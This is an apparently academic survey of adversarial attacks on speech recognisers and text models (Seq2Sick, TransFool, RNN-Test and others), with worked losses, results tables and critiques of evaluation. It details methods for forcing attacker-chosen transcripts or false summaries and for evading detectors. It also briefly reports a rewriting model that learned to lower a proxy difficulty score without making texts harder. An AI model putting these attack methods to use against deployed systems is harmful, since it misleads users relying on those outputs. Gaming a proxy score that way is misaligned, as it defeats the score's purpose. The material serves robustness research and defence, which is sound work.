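Liao and colleagues included the control that the 2017 test lacked by playing 100 unaltered recordings through the same loudspeaker and phones. The WER was 7.45% for these recordings and 78.23% for the attacked versions, so playback alone explains very little of the error. They used one indoor setting and three speakers, and describe the test as preliminary.

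### A defence that varies numerical precision

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defend a speech recogniser against attacks by randomly choosing the number format it uses for each recording. The choices are FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16 bits in different ways. Changing the format alters the recogniser's calculations only slightly, and a clear recording normally gets the same transcript in all three. An attack optimised for one format may only just reach its target, so a slight change can make it fail.

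They score the defence by the WER against the attacker's sentence, so a higher value is better for the defender. The sentence error rate is the share of transcripts with at least one error. Measured against the same sentence, it equals the attack's failure rate under the exact-match rule.

The table shows results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. Pizarro and colleagues made the attacks with each recogniser running in FP32, and all the attacks succeeded in that format. Each cell gives the WER against the target, then the sentence error rate.

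| Recogniser | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 | Random format |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 6% / 28% | 26% / 83% | 11% / 39% |
| Encoder-decoder with recurrent layers | 22% / 48% | 34% / 77% | 19% / 41% |
| Transformer | 25% / 35% | 44% / 57% | 24% / 31% |
| Whisper | 79% / 72% | 66% / 61% | 47% / 44% |

The random choice matches the attacker's format a third of the time, and the attack then works as before. For each of the four recognisers, more than half of the attacks still produced the exact sentence, so an attacker who can try again will soon succeed.

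Exact match can also make an attack look less successful than WER does. For wav2vec 2.0, 39% of the attacks failed by exact match, but the WER was only 11%. If the sentences were of similar length, the failed transcripts had an average WER of about 28% against the attacker's sentence, so most of that sentence was still there and a voice assistant might act on it.

Neither rate measures whether the recogniser recovered what the speaker said. Pizarro and colleagues report the WER against the correct transcript only for unaltered recordings, where changing the number format hardly affects it for most models. The exception is the recurrent encoder-decoder trained in FP16, whose WER rises from 2.9% to 3.8% with random formats and to 5.8% in BF16.

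The same idea can detect attacks. The recogniser transcribes a recording in all three formats, and the average WER between the transcripts is the suspicion score. Pizarro and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording has a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5. They obtained 0.91 to 0.98 for the CTC and recurrent models, and 0.75 to 0.86 for the transformer and Whisper.

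They then tested an attacker who knows about the defence. The detector's score, like the WER, has no useful gradient because it depends on decoded text, so the attacker instead minimises the average loss over the three formats. On German recordings, each of these attacks produced its exact target, and the AUROC fell to 0.47 or 0.48.

Combining the precision test with a detector that measures the network's uncertainty made such attacks louder but didn't stop them. With the strongest combination, their average SNR over short segments fell from between 17 and 19 dB to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, and detection was still close to guessing. At that level the noise is about as strong as the speech, so a person would hear it, but with nobody listening, the recogniser would still transcribe the attacker's sentence.

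## Text models: choosing which words to change

The attacks on speech recognisers change audio samples by tiny amounts. An attacker can't change a word this way, because words are discrete. A text model represents each word as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker with full access to the model can calculate how changing that vector would affect a loss. But moving the vector along the gradient usually produces one that doesn't match any word.

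### Snapping to the nearest word

Suppose each of a model's word embeddings has two numbers, and an attacker wants to raise some loss by replacing "off" in "turn off the kitchen light". The gradient of that loss at the embedding of "off" is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "off" | Rise in the loss predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | (1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 0 |
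| on | (1.5, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| down | (0.4, 1.8) | 1.00 | 0 |
| out | (2.2, 1.0) | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| orchestra | (5.0, 2.0) | 4.12 | 3.80 |

A step of length 0.2 along the gradient leads to (1.16, 1.12). The nearest word is still "off", so snapping to it undoes the step, as it would any step shorter than 0.75. A step of length 2 leads to (2.6, 2.2), where the nearest word is "out", 1.26 away. The increase in loss predicted from the gradient is 2.0 for the step itself but only 0.96 for "out".

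The problem is worse in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. If words were scattered at random in 300 dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and the direction from one word to another would typically be within about 0.06 of zero. Even the best of 40,000 words would reach only about 0.24, so a move to any real word would be mostly perpendicular to the gradient. Real embeddings form clusters, so these figures are only a rough guide.

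Cheng and colleagues tried the obvious method of changing the word vectors freely and replacing them with the nearest real words only at the end. They used it for keyword attacks on a system that summarises news sentences from the Gigaword collection, and all 100 attempts failed.

Snapping after every step keeps the sentence made of real words, but it also undoes small steps, and the search can cycle through sentences it has already tried. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' TransFool and the keyword attack in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) therefore accept the snapped sentence only if it is new. Otherwise, they continue from the unsnapped vectors. In the example, four steps of 0.2 in the same direction would add up to 0.8, just enough to reach "out".

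*NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) applies gradient steps and snapping to a single inserted word. The word starts as a random vocabulary entry, and the search changes it to make a translation model ignore the sentence after it.

### Scoring every possible replacement

Michel and colleagues avoid the empty space by scoring only real words. If $\mathbf w_i$ is the embedding of the word at position $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf w}$ that of a candidate replacement, the score is

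$$(\hat{\mathbf w}-\mathbf w_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf w_i}L_{adv},$$

which is how much the adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ would rise if it were a straight slope. The last column of the table gives these scores. The attack replaces the word at the position where the best candidate scores highest, and repeats this if it may change more words.

The method is fast because computing the scores takes one backward pass through the network and one matrix multiplication. Trying every single-word replacement in a 20-word sentence, with a vocabulary of 40,000 words, would take 800,000 runs of the model.

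The weakness of this method is that it often gives the highest score to a distant word. In the example, "orchestra" has by far the highest score, but it is so far from "off" that the gradient at "off" predicts the loss there poorly. Michel and colleagues give this as one reason for allowing only the ten nearest words in one version of their attack. If the example allowed only the three nearest words, the method would choose "out".

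Another remedy is to use the scores only to make a shortlist. The attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) runs the model on the top 50 candidates for each position and keeps the one with the best true loss. In their 2026 search for texts that are hard to translate, Kalikman and colleagues keep 50 versions of a text at once, sample 64 promising replacements for each, and evaluate all 3,200 or so results before choosing the next 50.

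#### Rewarding an error at each step

Michel and colleagues' loss rewards the attack for making the translator go wrong at each step, on the assumption that it has written everything correctly up to that point:

$$L_{adv}=\sum_{t}\log\big(1-p(y_t\mid \hat x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the altered sentence and $y_t$ is the correct word at step $t$. TransFool instead lowers the average of $\log p(y_t\mid\dots)$. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word before turning the scores into probabilities. If the correct word has probability $p$, Michel and colleagues' loss pushes its logit down with strength $p$, and TransFool's does so with strength $1-p$. These strengths are 0.99 and 0.01 for a word with probability 0.99, and 0.05 and 0.95 for a word whose probability has fallen to 0.05. Michel and colleagues' loss therefore concentrates on correct words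 that still have high probability, while TransFool's keeps pushing down those whose probability is already low.

This should favour Michel and colleagues' nearest-word attack, but the amount of searching evidently matters more. On one English-to-French translator, TransFool cut the BLEU score by more than half for 69% of sentences, while the nearest-word attack did so for 37%. TransFool can run for 500 rounds and checks the actual translation as it goes. It averaged 26 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.5 for the nearest-word attack.

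#### Pieces of words

Many newer models split words into pieces, and replacing one piece can create a string that isn't a word, such as "frontd", which appeared in one of Kalikman and colleagues' searches. When the model reads the altered text again, it may also split it into different pieces from the ones the attacker chose. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore calculated all their results after splitting the finished text again.

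### How Seq2Sick works

Cheng and colleagues released Seq2Sick in 2018 and published it in 2020. It can change all the input words at once instead of choosing one replacement at a time. It has one loss for producing outputs that differ from the original output at every position and another for producing outputs that contain chosen keywords.

#### The loss for no shared word

Let $s_t$ be the word at position $t$ of the original output, $z_t^{(y)}$ the logit of word $y$ at that position for the altered input, and $M$ the length of the original output. The loss, which the attack minimises, is

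$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}\Big\}.$$

If the original word has a logit of 5.2 and the highest logit among the other words is 4.0, that position contributes 1.2 to the loss. If the original word's logit falls to 3.1 and the highest other logit rises to 4.6, the difference is −1.5, but with $\epsilon=1$ the contribution stops at −1. Once the original word is at least $\epsilon$ below the highest-scoring alternative, widening the gap no longer reduces the loss, so the search can work on other positions. Carlini and Wagner's second loss for speech also stops rewarding further gains for target symbols that already score highest.

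#### The keyword loss and its mask

A keyword may appear anywhere in the output, so the loss looks for the position where it is closest to winning:

$$L=\sum_{k\in K}\ \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y\neq k}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Big\},$$

where $K$ is the set of keywords. The trouble is that two keywords may aim for the same place. Suppose that "police" and "arrest" trail the leading word by these amounts:

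| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| police | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| arrest | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The keywords "police" and "arrest" both come closest to being the top-scoring word at position 2, but only one word can go there. Cheng and colleagues add a mask that sets the loss at a position to infinity once a keyword scores highest there. When "police" scores highest at position 2, the attack tries to place "arrest" at position 3 instead.

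As printed, the mask also blocks "police" itself from position 2, so the attack would try to place that word a second time. The accompanying text mentions only the remaining keywords, so the program presumably does not try to place a keyword again once it is in place.

#### Keeping most words unchanged

The whole problem, with $x_i$ as the embedding of input word $i$, $\delta_i$ as the change to it and $W$ as the set of real word embeddings, is

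$$\min_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{w\in W}\lVert x_i+\delta_i-w\rVert_2 \quad\text{such that every } x_i+\delta_i\in W .$$

The term with $\lambda_1$, called a group lasso, limits how many words change. Each round, it shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed length and sets any shorter one to zero. If the fixed length is 0.2, a change of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, shrinks to length 0.3, while a change of (0.1, 0.1) becomes zero and the original word stays. The more usual penalty on squared lengths would shrink both by the same percentage, so neither would reach zero. Cheng and colleagues found that penalty unsuitable because it changes almost every word a little, so most of the input words would be different after snapping.

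The $\lambda_2$ term pulls each vector towards the nearest word, to keep the search out of regions with no words. The distance is zero for a real word, so this term can only have an effect before the vectors snap to words.

One round of the search runs as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every word of the input.
2. Shorten the existing changes and delete the smallest.
3. Move all the vectors along the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss.
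4. Replace each vector with the nearest real word.

### Results on recurrent networks

Cheng and colleagues attacked LSTM encoder-decoders that use attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual input words. The table gives their results for 1,000 Gigaword sentences, averaging 30.1 words each, and for 500 captions, averaging 11.5 words each, that a second network translated from English into German.

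| Required output | Gigaword: success | Gigaword: words changed | Translation: success | Translation: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared word at any position | 86.0% | 2.17 (7%) | 89.4% | 3.5 (30%) |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 (7%) | 100% | 1.8 (16%) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 (16%) | 91.0% | 4.0 (35%) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 (29%) | 69.6% | 5.3 (46%) |

Projecting onto real words during the search matters, because projecting only at the end failed on every keyword trial. The success rates for one and two keywords are high even though the keywords were random.

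The number of changed words is similar in the two tasks, but the captions are much shorter. For the no-shared-word attack, the altered Gigaword sentences had a BLEU score of 0.828 against their originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the altered captions scored 0.349. Replacing almost a third of a caption's words largely makes it a new caption, so a good translator should produce a largely new translation.

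The examples of keyword attacks raise the same doubt. To get "police arrest" into summaries, Seq2Sick inserted "detectives" and "apprehended" into one sentence, "nordic detectives" into another and "cops cops" into a third. To get "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into a German translation, it changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". The new input contains "dog", so "Hund", half of the target, was a correct translation.

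Cheng and colleagues note that the inserted words and the keywords occur together in the training data, and they attribute the errors to the network attending to the wrong words. But replacing "detectives" with "police" is part of what a summariser is meant to do. The example with "cops cops" is more convincing. The original sentence reports that Boris Yeltsin stayed at home with a respiratory infection, and the new summary is "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". This summary is fluent but false, because the altered sentence mentions no arrest.

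### Sentiment is not meaning

Cheng and colleagues say their altered inputs keep the original meaning. As evidence, they ran 500 sentences through an online sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. The label changed for only 11 sentences (2.2%).

The sentiment test is far too weak to support the claim of equivalence. In one successful attack, Seq2Sick replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" in a sentence saying that Slobodan Milosevic "has ordered most units of his army back to their barracks". The summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The new sentence has lost its main verb and no longer reports what Milosevic did, but the replacement is unlikely to change the classifier's output because a first name has no sentiment. The test would probably also pass "turn on the kitchen light" as equivalent to "turn off the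 kitchen light". Even random replacements might change few of the classifier's outputs, and Cheng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

They also measured perplexity, a language model's average surprise per word, to show that the inputs keep their grammatical structure. On one of the news collections, where texts average 35.5 words, perplexity rose from 102 to 114 for the no-shared-word attack, 160 for the one-keyword attack and 352 for the two-keyword attack. Because perplexity averages over all the words, it understates the damage at the changed words. The two-keyword attack changed an average of 5.57 words per text, so on average each change made the text roughly 2,700 times less probable.

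Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good English either. The texts from one version of Kalikman and colleagues' method had an average perplexity of 68.5, slightly better than the originals' 69.3, but people rated their grammar much lower than that of the originals. The method had selected texts for low perplexity, so this score was bound to overstate their quality.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted Seq2Sick into an untargeted attack and ran it on transformer translation models. In a sentence about Oregon's part in a large experiment with drivers, the attack changed "The most eager is Oregon" to "The most buzz is FREE" and "enlisting 5,000 drivers" to "chooseing Games comments". Human raters found the sentences produced by TransFool, the group's own attack, more fluent and closer to the original meaning than Seq2Sick's.

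A likely reason is that Seq2Sick measures closeness with the translator's embeddings, whereas TransFool uses those of a language model and also penalises text to which the language model assigns low probability. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues gave TransFool the translator's embeddings and adjusted its settings to keep the success rate about the same, similarity to the original fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The choice of embeddings therefore affects how much of the original meaning is preserved.

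### Are sequence models inherently more robust?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. Their argument has these steps:

1. An image can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but a text can only change by whole words, so an attacker has fewer options and people notice the changes more easily.
2. A classifier has perhaps ten or a thousand labels, but a sequence model has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs.
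3. A particular output is therefore very hard to reach, and some sentences may be impossible to produce.
4. Sequence models are thus harder to attack than classifiers.

Text has to be changed in whole words whether the model outputs a label or a sequence. Papernot and colleagues worked under this constraint with a text classifier and flipped the label of every film review in their training set. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence but takes continuous input, and Carlini and Wagner produced the exact target phrase in all 1,000 of their attacks on one. Their result suggests that a nearly unlimited set of possible outputs is not a strong protection by itself.

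A large set of possible outputs helps a model only against an attacker who wants one particular sentence. It makes an untargeted attack easier, because more outputs count as wrong. Cheng and colleagues themselves treat changing the output in any way as trivial.

An obvious change can also make a model fail. A reader would spot "jean-sebastien" at once, but the summariser still failed, and an automatic system may have no reader to catch the change.

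A failed search is weak evidence that no adversarial input exists. Replacing two words of a 30-word sentence from a vocabulary of 40,000 allows about 700 billion different inputs, and Seq2Sick tries very few of them. The gradient attack by Burnyshev and colleagues, who say in their title that translation models "stand strong", also leaves most possible inputs untried because it can change each position only once.

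#### Transformers

Cheng and colleagues tested one transformer and found that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate and produced inputs that differed more from the originals. They took this as a sign that the transformer was more robust. Michel and colleagues found mixed results. Transformers lost less quality than LSTMs in all six of their comparisons under letter swaps and unrestricted replacements, but more when each word could only be replaced by one of its ten nearest neighbours (18.6 to 20.7% against 15.0 to 17.1%). Nearest neighbours depend on each network's own embeddings, so the two architectures were not tested on the same changes.

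Later attacks have done better. Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared three attacks on two transformer translation models, Marian and mBART50, translating from English into French, German and Chinese. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half.

| Attack | Success rate | Share of tokens changed | Similarity of input to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 24–36% | 14–18% | 0.67–0.78 |
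| Nearest words | 27–39% | 16–21% | 0.82–0.90 |
| TransFool | 58–74% | 8–14% | 0.83–0.90 |

TransFool succeeded about twice as often as Seq2Sick against these translators while changing fewer tokens. Much of the translators' apparent robustness to Seq2Sick therefore came from the limits of that attack.

Some of TransFool's measured success comes from changing what the source sentence means, not from causing translation errors. In one example it changed "Oregon" to "Quebec", so a correct translation would change too. The translator also made a real mistake by leaving out that Quebec was the most eager. To separate the two effects, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated each sentence into French and back, then compared the result with the sentence they had started from. The average on a learned similarity score fell from 0.81 for the original sentences to 0.73 for the altered ones. The translator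 got worse, but by much less than the fall in BLEU suggests.

#### Online services and large language models

An attacker doesn't need the target's gradients either. Wang and colleagues, who attacked commercial translators in 2025, choose words with their own small classifier. They delete each word in turn, measure how far the deletion moves the classifier's output towards a distant category, and then replace the most influential words with synonyms. For English-to-French translation, a single altered version of each sentence lowered BLEU by 23% on Google's service, 41% on Alibaba's and 40% on Baidu's. With five versions to choose from, the falls were 27%, 49% and 46%. Harmless synonyms can lower BLEU too, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much random synonyms would have lowered it.

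Kalikman and colleagues' study includes a large language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their stronger method affected the more capable systems only slightly less than NLLB, an older and weaker translator. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lowered estimated translation quality by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, compared with 0.13 for NLLB.

Some of this difficulty comes from the altered English. In one altered text, certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes, and NLLB wrote in German that the methods are not helpful. Kalikman and colleagues count this as an error, but the phrase has no correct translation, and a human translator might well have guessed the same. NLLB clearly failed in another case, where it dropped a sentence about a woman laughing as she filmed a fight, although it had translated the sentence correctly before the alteration.

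Gradients may not be necessary for this kind of test. Kalikman and colleagues also asked a language model to replace exactly two words in each text to make it harder to translate. This lowered the average quality estimate from 0.93 to 0.86, the same as their simpler gradient method and not far from the 0.82 of the stronger one. Human raters, however, gave translations of the language model's versions 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 and 3.4 for those of the two gradient methods. The gradient methods' English was also less grammatical.

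Zogaj and colleagues found a related problem when training a model to rewrite texts. One version learned to lower the score from Sentinel, a program that predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone. The score fell, but the estimated quality of the actual translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. Only the versions rewarded based on real translations made the texts harder to translate.

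## Disturbing the hidden state: RNN-Test

The testing tool RNN-Test searches for inputs that disturb a recurrent network's internal state, and only afterwards checks whether the output got worse. The attacks on translators and summarisers in the previous section all started instead from a decision about the output, such as which words it should lose or gain. Guo and colleagues introduced RNN-Test in 2019 for a language model and a spelling corrector, and later extended it to speech.

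RNN-Test evaluates altered inputs by each task's performance measure, which is perplexity, word error rate (WER) or BLEU, because recognising an adversarial input without a class label "has no standards yet". The search never uses these measures, so it can run on very different models.

### Pushing the states apart

RNN-Test works on the states of an LSTM. At each step, the cell state $c_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ determine the hidden state, $h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$. The tool records the hidden and cell states of every layer at every step, and then looks for a change to the input that increases

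$$h_{t-1}+c_t-h_t .$$

The objective aims to increase the previous hidden state and the current cell state while decreasing the current hidden state. Normally a higher cell state gives a higher hidden state, so the objective opposes the network's usual behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this maximising the inconsistency of the states.

Suppose that, for a single component of each vector, $h_{t-1}=0.2$, $c_t=1.0$ and the output gate is 0.9, so that $h_t=0.9\times0.76=0.69$. The objective is $0.2+1.0-0.69=0.51$. If an altered input raises $h_{t-1}$ to 0.3 and $c_t$ to 1.5 but lowers the output gate to 0.3, $h_t$ falls to 0.27 and the objective rises to 1.53.

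The objective can also rise without any inconsistency. If the gate stays at 0.9 and the cell state goes from 1.0 to 2.0, the hidden state rises from 0.69 to 0.87, as it normally would. The objective still rises by 0.82, because tanh flattens large values and the cell state has no upper limit.

A more basic weakness is that disturbing the hidden state need not change the text. Suppose a recogniser's last layer computes a score of $2h_1$ for the letter "l" and $h_1+h_2$ for "n", and the hidden state is (0.7, 0.2). The correct letter, "l", scores higher, by 1.4 to 0.9. Lowering $h_1$ to 0.4 leaves it ahead by 0.8 to 0.6. Lowering $h_2$ to −0.3 instead is a bigger disturbance, but it widens the lead to 1.4 against 0.4. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether RNN-Test's objective leads to bad transcripts.

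### Counting covered states

RNN-Test adds an idea from software testing. Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because a fault can go unnoticed in code that no test runs. A neural network runs all its code on every input, so researchers instead track which internal values the tests have produced.

RNN-Test has two such measures. For hidden-state coverage, an entry of the hidden state counts as covered once some input has made it the largest entry in its vector. Consider a network with one layer, two time steps and four numbers per hidden state, which makes eight entries in all:

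| Input | Hidden state at step 1 | Hidden state at step 2 | Entries covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, **0.7**, −0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1, −0.5, **0.6**) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| B | (0.0, **0.5**, 0.4, −0.1) | (**0.8**, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

Input B covers only one new entry, since the second entry at step 1 was already covered. An input can add at most one entry per layer and step, so a few inputs can't cover much of a network with thousands of entries. Guo and colleagues found that this measure always stayed very low.

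Cell-state coverage divides the range of values into sections. With five equal sections between −1 and 1, the top one runs from 0.6 to 1. If input A puts two of the eight cell-state entries in that section, its coverage is 25%, and if input B adds a third entry, coverage rises to 37.5%. The same entry can count in several sections because different inputs give it different values. The outer sections are harder to reach than the inner ones.

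To use coverage as a guide, the tool picks some uncovered states, such as cell states close to the edge of an outer section, and adds them to the objective with a weight. The search then tries to raise the inconsistency and these states together. Guo and colleagues tuned the number of states and the weight for each model.

### From the gradient to a new input

RNN-Test changes the input in the direction given by the gradient of the combined objective. For speech, it adds the change to the recording. For text, it picks one word or character at random and multiplies the gradient by 1, 2, 3 and so on. After each multiplication, it adds the result to the original embedding and finds the nearest real word or character, stopping as soon as that word or character differs from the original.

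In the example with the two-number embeddings, suppose the gradient at "off" is (0.16, 0.12), which has length 0.2. Moving from "off" by 1, 2 or 3 times the gradient reaches points where "off" is still the nearest word. Moving by 4 times the gradient reaches (1.64, 1.48), where "out" is slightly nearer, so the tool replaces "off" with "out". If the largest allowed multiple were 3, the tool would leave the sentence unchanged.

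This search avoids the problem of snapping undoing small steps. But it takes the first new word it reaches, without checking whether that word raises the objective. Guo and colleagues argue that the nearest word should be suitable because trained embeddings carry meaning. Cheng and colleagues warned about this assumption.

### Results on DeepSpeech

For speech, Guo and colleagues attacked a pretrained version of DeepSpeech with 20 clips from Common Voice and ran each method three times. They compared RNN-Test with random noise and with two adapted classifier attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DLFuzz. DLFuzz, an earlier tool of theirs, is guided by neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that tests have activated. They also tried each kind of coverage as the only objective.

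| Change to the recordings | Reported WER | BLEU | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 0.796 | – |
| Random noise | 5.35 | 0.800 | 40.67% |
| Neuron coverage alone | 5.45 | 0.801 | 10% |
| Hidden-state coverage alone | 5.65 | 0.791 | 40% |
| Cell-state coverage alone | 5.35 | 0.794 | 55% |
| DLFuzz | 6.18 | 0.786 | 67.5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 6.65 | 0.747 | 90% |
| RNN-Test with cell-state coverage | 7.80 | 0.720 | 100% |
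| RNN-Test with hidden-state coverage | 8.10 | 0.703 | 100% |

#### What the WER column measures

The paper does not give a unit for the WER, and 5.50 does not match the 16% that it lists as the recogniser's usual error rate. The column probably gives the average number of edits per clip, because nearly all the speech values in the paper's tables are multiples of 0.05, as averages of whole numbers over 20 clips would be. (The exception, 6.18, is the rounded midpoint between two such multiples.) Averages of true error rates would hardly ever fit this pattern. The edits are more likely to be to characters than to words, because a BLEU score of 0.80 would be surprising if more than five words were wrong in each short sentence.

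On that reading, the 20 original transcripts contained 110 errors in total. Random noise reduced this to 107, the fast gradient sign method raised it to 133, and the better version of RNN-Test raised it to 162.

The paper's headline percentages are harder to interpret because they compare RNN-Test with other methods instead of with the unaltered recordings. The "17.29% higher WER" is the relative difference between 7.80 for RNN-Test and 6.65 for the fast gradient sign method. The "32.5% higher" success rate is the gap in percentage points between RNN-Test and DLFuzz. Compared with the unaltered recordings, RNN-Test raised the error score by 42% with cell-state coverage and 47% with hidden-state coverage.

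#### What the success rate counts

Random noise has a success rate of about 41% because any worsening counts as a success. Cell-state coverage alone had a success rate of 55% but the same average error score as random noise, so it too improved some transcripts by enough to outweigh the ones it made worse.

RNN-Test's 100% is still far above the rate for random noise. If each clip had a 41% chance of getting worse, all 20 would almost never do so. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is much less certain, since 90% and 100% differ by only two clips out of 20. If two failures fell at random among 40 attempts, both would belong to the same method almost half the time. The error totals (133 and 162) are better evidence that RNN-Test did more damage, though the sample is small.

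Some successes also matter little to a user. In one example, "the shop as closed on mondays" became "the shop as close tan monas". Three of the six words changed, but a reader would immediately notice the error and might even guess the original.

#### Which part of the objective did the work

No results table includes RNN-Test without coverage, so we can only infer how much the inconsistency objective contributed. Coverage alone had about as little effect as random noise. Adding hidden-state coverage to the fast gradient sign method raised its error score only from 6.65 to 6.75, or two more errors across 20 clips, and left its success rate at 90%. Most of RNN-Test's effect on speech therefore probably came from the inconsistency objective, which pushes the states apart.

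Guo and colleagues also call the changes imperceptible because their average size was below 0.04 in the Euclidean norm, but they did not test this with listeners. They do not report the average size of the random noise they used to check the attacks, so the noise may have been weaker or stronger than the attacks.

### testRNN: changes in memory over time

Two other tools from 2019 measure the states of recurrent networks, but their developers generated adversarial inputs mostly for classifiers. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises an LSTM's memory. One of its measures adds up the positive and the negative entries of the hidden state separately and compares each sum with its value at the previous step. If the hidden state goes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.4), the positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the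 negative sum from −0.2 to −0.6. The sizes of the two changes add up to $0.3+0.4=0.7$. A step counts as covered when some test produces a total change above a chosen threshold.

Another measure applies a threshold to the average forget gate to find steps at which the network keeps most of its memory. A third tracks the hidden state over several steps, divides its curve into segments, and labels each segment with a symbol, such as "a" for low, "b" for middling and "c" for high. With three symbols and five segments there are $3^5=243$ possible patterns, and coverage is the share of these that the tests have produced.

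The success rule is the one used for classifiers, with a fixed limit on the distance from a known input. In *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied the method to handwritten digits, film reviews, videos and molecules. For molecules, the task was to predict a number for how readily a substance dissolves in fat. Each molecule has several valid spellings in chemists' notation, and the tool switched between them. Switching doesn't change the molecule, so the correct output is guaranteed to stay the same, which is true of few text attacks.

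Guo and colleagues compared RNN-Test with testRNN on digits. They reported that 69.6% of RNN-Test's altered images were adversarial, against 3.15% for the better version of testRNN. The comparison is unfair because RNN-Test follows a gradient and makes one altered image per original, while testRNN makes many random variations and counts them all. The two tools also ran on different networks, and the testRNN figures come from 2,000 test cases. The later version of Huang and colleagues' paper gives 244 adversarial images among 10,000, or 2.4%.

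### DeepStellar: a map of the states

In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues grouped a network's states into boxes. They ran the training data through the network and recorded every state vector. They kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, and divided each direction into equal intervals. Three directions with ten intervals each give up to 1,000 boxes. For one version of DeepSpeech, whose state vectors have 4,096 numbers, the training recordings produced states in 595 of these boxes. Du and colleagues counted how often the network moved from one box to another, which gave them a probability for each of 13,643 transitions.

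State coverage is the share of boxes visited in training that the tests also visit, and transition coverage is the equivalent share for moves between boxes. The map can also be used to measure how similarly the network processes two recordings, by dividing the number of boxes that both visit by the number that at least one visits. For "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the similarity was 0.71.

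This similarity makes it possible to test the idea behind RNN-Test, that disturbing the states disturbs the output. Du and colleagues made 10,000 slightly altered recordings by changing speed or volume, filtering the sound or adding noise. They compared the similarity of the states before and after each alteration with the number of word edits between the two transcripts. On the best grid, the rank correlation was −0.54 for one version of DeepSpeech and −0.62 for another, so larger disturbances tended to go with larger changes in the transcript, but only loosely. On the finest grid, the correlation for the first version was only −0.06, probably because the states of two recordings rarely fall in the same tiny box.

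They also used the map to detect attacks. The recogniser transcribes a recording, a speech synthesiser reads the transcript aloud, and the detector compares the states that the two recordings produce. The states should be similar if the transcript matches what the speaker said. If an attacker chose the transcript, the synthetic speech sounds quite different from the original recording.

On targeted attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method, the best AUROC among 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure was 0.89, and several combinations were no better than guessing. The paper's introduction describes the 0.89 as detecting 89% of the attacks, but AUROC measures ranking, not the share of attacks detected.

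### Does more coverage find more faults?

Du and colleagues used coverage to generate new adversarial inputs only for digit classifiers. The search altered 100 images for six hours and kept any variation that reached new boxes or transitions. The table gives averages of five runs on an LSTM. DeepTest, an earlier tool, uses neuron coverage.

| Guide for the search | State coverage | Transition coverage | Adversarial images |
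|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| None (random) | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| Neuron coverage (DeepTest) | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

The search guided by state coverage found about 40 times as many adversarial images as random search, but higher coverage did not always mean more adversarial images. Random search reached more transitions than the state-guided search, even though it found far fewer adversarial images. The transition-guided search matched the best state coverage and had by far the best transition coverage, but it found less than half as many adversarial images as the state-guided search. On another small recurrent classifier, the state-guided search had a smaller advantage, finding 69,777 adversarial images to random search's 19,738, or about 3.5 times as many.

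Huang and colleagues ran DeepStellar on their own digit classifier and got the opposite order, with 1,588 adversarial images for state guidance and 1,661 for transition guidance. They gave each method 100,000 test cases, whereas Du and colleagues gave each method six hours. Guidance that is quicker to compute allows more images to be tested in six hours, so part of the original advantage may have come from speed.

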